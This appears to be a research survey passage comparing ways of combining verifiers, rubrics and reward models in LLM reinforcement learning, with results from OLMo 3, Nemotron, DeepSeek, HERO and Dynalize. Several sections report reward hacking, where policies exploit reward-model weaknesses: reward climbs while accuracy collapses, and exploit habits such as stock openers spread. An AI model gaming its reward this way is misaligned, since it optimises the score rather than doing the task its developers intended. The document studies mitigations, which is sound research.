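The Allen Institute for AI used almost pure routing for its open models in *Olmo 3* (2025). Math answers earn 1 if they match the reference and 0 otherwise. The score for code comes from running tests. If a prompt sets constraints, the response earns 1 only if it meets all of them. For general chat, a language model scores the response from 0 to 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer.

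Routing avoids an explicit weight between scores, but the balance still depends on the number of prompts of each kind and the scale of their rewards. The OLMo team used roughly equal amounts of data from each domain. It also subtracted the group's mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so that very easy and very hard problems would not get extra influence.

Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation also affects the balance between verifiers and judges. Suppose a verifier scores four responses to one prompt 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a judge scores four responses to a chat prompt 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1 for both prompts. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 for the verifier's prompt and ±0.05 for the judge's, so the verifier's signal is ten times as strong.

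In OLMo 3's training, only a verifier scores constrained prompts, which is consistent with the decline in answer quality that Yoon and colleagues found in the model. AlpacaEval 2 tests ordinary requests, similar to the prompts that went to the judge, and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on it rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier approach of training in separate stages. This doesn't directly conflict with DeepSeek's finding on timing, because DeepSeek limited one kind of reward within a stage, while NVIDIA compared whole training sequences.

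In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that mixing all the domains weakened each one's training signal as their number grew, because each supplied only a few examples per batch. After a mixed stage, NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and used them to train the final model. The final model writes a response, and the relevant teacher's probabilities show which tokens to make more or less likely.

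DeepSeek replaced its mixed stage with a similar method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the specialists and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. Minimizing this sum pulls the final model toward the specialists. Developers no longer have to put a math verifier and a chat judge on one scale, but they still have to decide how much each specialist counts. DeepSeek says the weights typically reflect the specialists' relative importance, without giving values.

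Preference data can also keep a specialist model from overfitting to rules. NVIDIA trained its instruction-following teacher partly with program checks and LLM judges, and added preference training to preserve the quality of its responses. The final model scored 81.7 on IFBench, up from 78.4 after the mixed stage. NVIDIA doesn't report results for this teacher without the preference data, so we don't know how much that data contributed.

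### Combining scores on the same response

One of the few recipes with a published weight comes from *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to make teaching materials. The reward for a slide is

$$R_{\text{slide}} = 0.6\,R_{\text{vision}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{rule}}$$

A vision model gives the first score, and a program that checks for faults such as overlapping elements and overflowing tables gives the second. Both scores run from 0 to 5, and the combined score weights them 0.6 and 0.4, so one point from the vision model offsets 1.5 points from the program. An attractive slide with scores of 4.5 and 2 gets 3.5, while a plainer one with 3.5 and 4 gets 3.7.

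*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, combines a public reward model's raw score with a linear penalty on length. This penalty is a minimal explicit criterion, but it targets reward models' known bias toward longer responses.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) combines routing with a gate. Its developer, StepFun, sends problems with checkable answers to verifiers. For other prompts, a reward model reasons before comparing each response with a fixed reference, and StepFun converts the model's confidence into a probability that the response wins. StepFun builds a length penalty into this confidence score, then gives zero reward to any response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language.

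This reward has almost the same structure as the one Xu, Helenowski and colleagues used at Meta, which also uses a win probability as the reward only for responses that pass. The main uncertainty is how well StepFun can detect the faults. Its description of the rule doesn't specify whether programs or models check for them, and overconfidence in particular is hard to define precisely.

In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a recipe for training AI agents, a router sends each attempt at a task to rules, rubrics or both for scoring, based on information attached to the task. The recipe converts both kinds of reward to 0 or 1. If a rule check crashes, an LLM judge evaluates the attempt instead, so a software error doesn't count as a failed task.

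The GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.ai are harder to classify. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a "hybrid feedback system" made up of rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with reward models for the familiar reason that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. It also says that conventional reward models give more stable scores than those that generate a judgment, but are easier to hack.

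Z.ai says it blends these signals, but its account of the system gives no formula or weights, so it is unclear whether it applies them to the same response. It also calls basic correctness a prerequisite for the other goals. This suggests a gate, but a large weight on correctness or an earlier training stage for it could serve the same priority.

### Taking the higher of two scores

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QWENLONG-L1*, use the opposite of a gate, a rule in which passing either of two checks is enough:

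$$R(x,y) = \max\big(R_{\text{rule}}(y),\; R_{\text{judge}}(x,y)\big)$$

Researchers at Alibaba trained models to answer questions about long documents. A rule extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 only if it exactly matches the reference text. This rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "12 percent" instead of "12%", so a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also judges whether the two answers are equivalent.

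Suppose exact matching accepts 70% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If their mistakes on correct answers are independent, the two ways of combining them give these results:

| Rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either check suffices | 97% | 5% |
| Both checks must pass | 63% | 0% |

The judge will seldom reject an answer identical to the reference, so taking the maximum may accept few correct answers that the judge alone would miss. The rule also cannot lower the reward when the judge accepts a wrong answer, so if the policy finds such answers, it earns the full reward for them.

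Wan and colleagues call this a hybrid reward, but both parts check correctness and neither measures overall quality. Taking the maximum of the two scores works here because the rule's main fault is rejecting good answers. It would be a poor way to combine a safety rule with a helpfulness score, since a helpful response could earn a high reward even if it broke the rule.

*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, applies the same idea to a learned quality score:

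$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the known answer} \\ \sigma(r(y)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $\sigma(r)$ is always below 1, this is also a maximum. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, but a wrong answer with a raw score of 3 still earns 0.95. The reward model ranks only the wrong answers, because all correct ones get 1. This gives a training signal when every response fails, but it may favor the most polished wrong answer. With a gate, the reward model instead ranks the responses that pass, and all failures are treated alike.

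### Replacing the reward model with a judge

*DeepSeek-V4* still uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number. Instead, it collected training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model, which can reason in text before scoring, to evaluate the responses.

The policy serves as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and requires only a few human annotations, since the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. In describing the method, DeepSeek doesn't give a formula for turning a rubric into a reward or compare the method with the reward models it replaced.

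*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives one reason to use such a strong judge. It reports that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller. A judge that reasons helped but didn't solve the problem, so NVIDIA built a new judge from the Ultra model itself. DeepSeek's design automatically keeps the judge as capable as the policy, but it may also cause the judge to miss the policy's mistakes.

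NVIDIA's judge is a rubric-conditioned reward model that compares two responses. Given several principles, it scores and ranks both responses on each one, then gives an overall judgment. Only the overall scores are used in the reward. After each round of training, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses in the policy and collected data to address them. The company could change the principles between rounds without retraining the judge.

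Shan and Shao also list Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, but note that developers often only partly document these practices. Readers can't tell from the list or the label how much weight a criterion had. Kimi K2 is also no longer the newest Kimi model, since *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) cites a 2026 report on Kimi K3.

### What adoption can show

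A developer's choice of reward is evidence that the method can work at scale, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4, for example, DeepSeek changed the architecture, the training data and the way it merged skills, as well as the rewards. We therefore can't tell from V4's better results whether its rubric judge works better than a conventional reward model.

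*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) raises a similar problem with training data. Most published recipes use a mixture of datasets, so their results show the effect of the mixture but not of each dataset. The study trained the same starting model separately on each of five datasets. A comparable test of rewards would keep the model and prompts fixed and change only how the scores are combined.

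Even a comparison of a model before and after training can mislead if the measurement changes. CogEvol reports that an early bug in its evaluation software had inflated the gains from reinforcement learning. The paper also describes rescoring every baseline whenever the reward is revised, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

The missing weights make the recipes hard to reproduce. DeepSeek published the terms of R1's reward, for instance, but readers can't tell how much the format and language rewards mattered on general prompts without knowing the usual spread of the reward model's scores. The evidence comes mostly from developers of open models. Among developers of closed models, OpenAI has published formulas for two safety rewards, the sum in its rule-based rewards and the product it used for GPT-5.

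## Do hybrids beat either reward alone?

To test whether a hybrid reward beats its parts, researchers have to train at least three policies: one on the explicit criteria alone, one on the overall-quality signal alone, and one on both. All three should start from the same model and train on the same prompts for the same number of steps. Otherwise, something other than the reward may explain the result.

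The evaluation should also differ from both rewards. In the clinical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum of rubric items raised the score on detailed criteria. But when two judge models compared the answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in nearly all. A test that used only detailed criteria would have counted this training as a success. The same problem arises with reward models when the benchmark's judge shares their biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

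The result can also depend on when researchers stop training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its highest score on an outside test, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600 its test score had fallen, while the proxy score it was trained to increase had reached 72%. A fair comparison therefore needs both the best score and the score late in training.

Few studies meet all these conditions. OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards came close, but its rules-only policy still used the reward model on ordinary prompts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, report gains from what they call hybrid rewards, but their system routes each prompt to one type of scorer, with verifiers for math, code and factual questions and an LLM judge for creative writing. Their headline gain of 6.2% is over a policy trained with the same rewards on all the tasks mixed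 together, so it measures the benefit of training on the tasks in a particular order.

Their results show that training on other tasks can improve writing. A policy trained only on writing won 78.3% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, while one trained on the mixture won 83.0%. But the writing-only policy reached 82.5% when the researchers made its sampling less random during training. The verifiers may therefore have helped mainly by making the policy's output less random, rather than by having one reward check the other.

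### The closest test on chat prompts

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, compared a rubric reward, a learned reward model and several combinations of the two. They trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts for 600 steps, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-4.1 mini checked responses against the rubric, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the preference score. The outside test was Arena-Hard v2.0.

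| Reward | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.75 | 61.75 |
| Rubric only | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Reward model only | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| Sum of the two | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| Separately normalized scores, averaged | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| Same, with the overlap removed | 81.20 | 79.58 |

Every hybrid beat both single rewards, but most of the improvement came from the reward model. Late in training, the model trained with the reward model alone scored 15.3 points above the starting model, and adding the rubric raised the score by only 1.0 more. Xia and colleagues would have reported a gain of 10.7 points if they had compared the sum of the two rewards with the rubric alone, so a hybrid's apparent benefit depends heavily on which single reward is the baseline.

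Arena-Hard probably favors the reward model. Its judge compares whole answers, which is close to what a preference model learns to do, while a rubric splits an answer into separate requirements. The reward model's 9.7-point lead over the rubric might shrink on a test of factual accuracy or of following precise instructions.

### Removing what the rubric already explains

The best result in the table came from Xia and colleagues' method, which keeps only the part of the preference score that the rubric scores can't predict. This is meant to avoid counting the same quality twice, as adding the scores would do if the rubric and the reward model both rewarded clear reasoning.

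GPT-5.4 first sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. A typical rubric gives some dimensions far more weight than others, so the policy can raise its total by improving on those alone. Giving each dimension's raw score equal weight lowered the late Arena-Hard average from 67.41 with the plain rubric to 64.76, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the combined score. Normalizing each dimension within its group of responses before averaging raised the Arena-Hard result to 72.46.

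The researchers then add the preference score to the normalized dimensions. To remove the overlap, they use Cholesky whitening, which amounts to a series of regressions. Each regression predicts one score from the scores before it and keeps the residual, the part that the prediction misses. The preference score comes last, so its residual contains only what the rubric dimensions don't predict.

With a single rubric score, the calculation is short. Let $a$ be the normalized rubric score, $b$ the normalized preference score and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The best linear prediction of $b$ is $\rho a$, and dividing the residual by its standard deviation gives

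$$u = \frac{b - \rho a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.6. A response with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$ gets $u = 0$, because its preference score is exactly what the rubric score predicts. A response with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ gets $u = 1.25$, because its preference score reflects something good that the rubric doesn't measure.

This calculation also changes the balance between the two rewards. Adding the rubric score to the residual gives

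$$a + u = a + \frac{b - 0.6a}{0.8} = 0.25a + 1.25b$$

The preference score now counts five times as much as the rubric score. If the correlation were above 0.71, the rubric's weight would become negative, and a higher rubric score would lower the reward for a given preference score. The full method has up to five rubric dimensions, so its weights differ, but the result is still a weighted sum of normalized scores.

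Whitening may therefore have helped partly by shifting weight toward the better of the two rewards. Xia and colleagues did not compare whitening with a range of weighted sums that favored the reward model, so their experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from this shift and how much from removing overlap. More weight on the reward model can't fully explain the benefit, though, since the reward model alone scored 2.5 points lower than the whitened hybrid.

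### Large gains on benchmarks, smaller gains in training

Combining signals often helps much more with choosing between finished responses than with training a policy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tested the same combinations both ways. On RewardBench v2, the rubric did clearly better with an overall quality score than without one.

For the training test, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the policy and changed only the reward. They measured two kinds of instruction following and writing quality.

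| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork reward model only | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall score and program checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The overall score improved on the rubric by 7.7 points on the benchmark but by only 0.6 in training. The 1.0-point gain on IFEval is about as large as the rubric-only policy's standard deviation over three runs. The policy trained on the overall score alone nearly matched the rubric-only policy on IFEval, at 64.6, but did worse on WritingBench, at 53.2.

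The training schedule could explain some of the shrinkage, because the researchers steadily reduced the weight on the overall score during training. They did not test other schedules. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced both the rubric verdicts and the overall score, so the two signals probably shared some errors that a policy could exploit.

Program checks added more than the overall score did, but mostly on IFEval and IFBench, which test requirements that a program can check. On WritingBench, the checks added 0.9 points.

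This experiment doesn't show what happens when developers add a learned reward model to a rubric, because the overall score came from an LLM judge. The experiment used the Skywork reward model only on its own. The policy trained with it scored well on writing, slightly above the rubric-trained policy, but scored a point lower on IFEval than before training. Xia and colleagues used a reward model from the same family and found it far better than a rubric. The different benchmarks probably explain much of this disagreement, since two of the three scores in the table measure instruction following.

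The Skywork result also shows that a reward's score on a ranking benchmark can be a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it will perform. Skywork scored 84.1 on RewardBench v2, 7.1 points above the rubric, but the policy trained with Skywork averaged 3.0 points below the one trained with the rubric.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) also found smaller gains in training, though some were substantial. They added two checks to ArmoRM, the reward model that predicts its weights from the prompt. One check compares the factual claims in two responses and looks for evidence on the points where they differ. The other writes and runs a program for each formal constraint. A router selects the checks for each prompt, and the system adds their scores to ArmoRM's with equal weights.

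Across three benchmarks for reward models, ArmoRM averaged 56.5. Adding the checks raised this to 63.2 when small open models ran them and to 72.5 with GPT-4o mini. Most of the gain came from the checks themselves. When the researchers replaced both checks with a plain score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 55.4%. Irrelevant checks could slightly lower accuracy, since replacing only the constraint check raised the RM-Bench result to 74.7%.

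Peng and colleagues then used the version with small open models to choose training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which learned from them through DPO. The source of the responses made a large difference:

| Benchmark | Policy's own responses: ArmoRM | Policy's own responses: hybrid | Other models' responses: ArmoRM | Other models' responses: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 51.6 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
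| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.4 | 48.5 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 52.7 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 58.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 60.1 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

With the policy's own responses, the hybrid improved every score, mainly in factual accuracy and instruction following. Results were mixed when the responses came from other models. A policy may learn more from checks on its own responses because they contain its current faults. But the study didn't train a policy on the checks alone, so the checks might have produced these gains without ArmoRM.

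### In math, the way of combining decides

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, report some of the largest gains over both single rewards. Their method, HERO, combines a math verifier with a reward model trained to recognize good solutions. The verifier decides which of two narrow bands a solution's reward falls in, and the reward model decides where in that band it falls:

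$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha m & \text{if the verifier rejects the solution} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta m & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the reward model score, rescaled among solutions with the same verdict so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.05, accepted solutions with scores of 2 and 6 get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05. Rejected solutions with scores of 1, 4 and 5 get −0.05, 0.025 and 0.05. No rejected solution can get a higher reward than an accepted one, but the policy still gets a training signal when the verifier rejects every solution.

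HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues trained two small policies on three sets of problems: one with answers that a program can easily check, one with answers it can't, and a mixture. Each cell below gives two averages, the first for easily checked tests and the second for hard-to-check tests, on which GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with reference answers.

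| Policy and training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
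| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in all 12 comparisons, beating the better single reward by 1.7 to 9.2 points. It lost to a single reward on only 2 of 36 individual benchmark results.

The verifier's strictness helps explain why the reward model was useful. On 750 solutions to problems with awkward answer formats, one version of the verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected about a third of the right ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 92% of the right answers, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. In HERO, the reward model can still rank a right answer that the verifier rejects above other rejected answers. Consistent with this, ranking the rejected solutions helped more than ranking the accepted ones.

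A plain weighted sum of the same two rewards gave almost no benefit. Tao and colleagues tested three weights with Qwen3-4B on the easily checked problems:

| Reward | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
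| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum of the two rewards beat the verifier alone by 0.4 points on each test. The difference in scale between the two scores may have limited the gain. In some runs, the reward model's average score rose above 30, while the verifier gives at most 1. If the sum used raw scores, the reward model could have dominated it even with a weight of 0.1, and a smaller weight might have worked better.

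An earlier test showed that adding a reward model can hurt results. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report for a family of open models, describes training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A verifier gave 10 points for a correct answer, and in one set of runs the team added a reward model's score. The team tried six strengths of the drift penalty and got better GSM8K results with the verifier alone. Adding the reward model also made average scores across other tasks noisier.

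A reward model had little to add in this setup. GSM8K answers are single numbers, which a program can compare fairly reliably, so the verifier probably rejected few correct solutions. The policy had also already been trained on preferences. Even the verifier-only runs used a reward model to initialize the network that estimates expected rewards during training. The result is good evidence against adding raw reward model scores by default, but it comes from one type of task and doesn't test a method like HERO.

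### Small policies, single runs and familiar judges

Most of these results come from policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and it is hard to predict how they would change with size. A second reward may matter more for a larger policy, because it exploits more flaws in the first, as NVIDIA observed with its reward models. But a larger policy may also find responses that exploit both rewards.

Small differences may also be due to chance. Xia and colleagues averaged several checkpoints, and Tao and colleagues averaged eight sampled answers per problem on the easily checked tests. Averaging reduces noise in measuring a trained policy, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if training were repeated. A 1-point gap between a sum and a reward model is therefore weak evidence that one is better. HERO's 12-point lead over the verifier on HardVerify-Math is much harder to attribute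 to chance, since it amounts to about 30 of the test's 250 problems.

Human evaluation would reduce the problem of reward models and judges sharing the same tastes, but it is rare in this research. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, testing their image models on Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous outputs. Training with both kinds of reward raised one model's rating from 1,133 to 1,202. A stronger model rose from 1,204 to 1,224, a gain not much larger than the 13-point margin of error.

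Even these votes aren't fully independent of the reward, because one of the reward models learned from about 5 million earlier votes on the same site. The votes also compare the hybrid with the untrained model rather than with policies trained on each reward alone. In a separate experiment, Ban and colleagues trained on preference rewards alone and found that image quality soon stopped improving and then declined.

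Ban and colleagues also found that a simple weighted average of the rewards worked poorly. Their alternative uses detectors for known tricks, such as adding unrequested garbled text. If a detector finds a trick in an image, the preference score can lower the image's reward but not raise it. Images get no bonus for avoiding the tricks, so the policy can't collect reward just by satisfying the detectors.

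### Do hybrids prevent reward hacking or delay it?

A policy trained on a reward model alone can fail suddenly. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy this way on hard-to-check problems, its average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but its accuracy on a standard math test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. The paper's main comparison lists 79.6% on that test for a reward-model-only policy trained on similar problems, which must come from an earlier checkpoint or a different run. If it is an earlier checkpoint, the comparison understates how much a verifier helps in long training.

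Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied whether explicit criteria can stop this kind of decline in open-ended tasks. Their method, Dynalize, starts with a reward model and writes rules during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list:

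$$R_t(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j\in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $B_t$ is the list of penalties at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, counseling and creative writing. The counseling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgments, and the creative writing reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality.

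| Task and checkpoint | Reward model only | Reward model with evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, final | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The hybrid reached a higher peak than the reward model alone on both tasks, which suggests that the penalties improved what the policy learned and didn't only slow training down. Both hybrid policies still declined from their peaks, by 0.12 points in counseling and 1.6 in writing, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 for the reward model alone. Two hundred steps are too few to tell whether the hybrid would eventually fall as far.

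The habits show how a policy can move from one exploit to another. With the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as quickly until the system wrote a penalty for it. The system wrote 20 penalties for counseling, and the list tended to grow because the most common habits became rarer but didn't disappear.

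By the end of training, over 90% of the reward-model-only policy's counseling replies showed at least one of these 20 habits. Its replies averaged more than four habits each, compared with fewer than two for the hybrid's. This count favors the hybrid because the list contains habits that the system had already found and penalized during the hybrid's training. The count would not include any habit the system had not yet noticed.

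The outside benchmark is better evidence that the policy improved rather than replacing one fault with another. At the end of training, the hybrid scored higher on all five aspects of counseling. It led by 1.14 points on avoiding communication problems typical of AI, but by only 0.19 on clinical accuracy. Penalties for repeated phrases and stacked questions would have this effect, since they improve how a reply reads more than its clinical judgment.

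Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. Policies still learned to exploit the retrained model, and adding penalties during training still helped. The researchers did not train a policy on the penalties alone, which would make little sense here because a policy could avoid every penalty by writing an empty reply.
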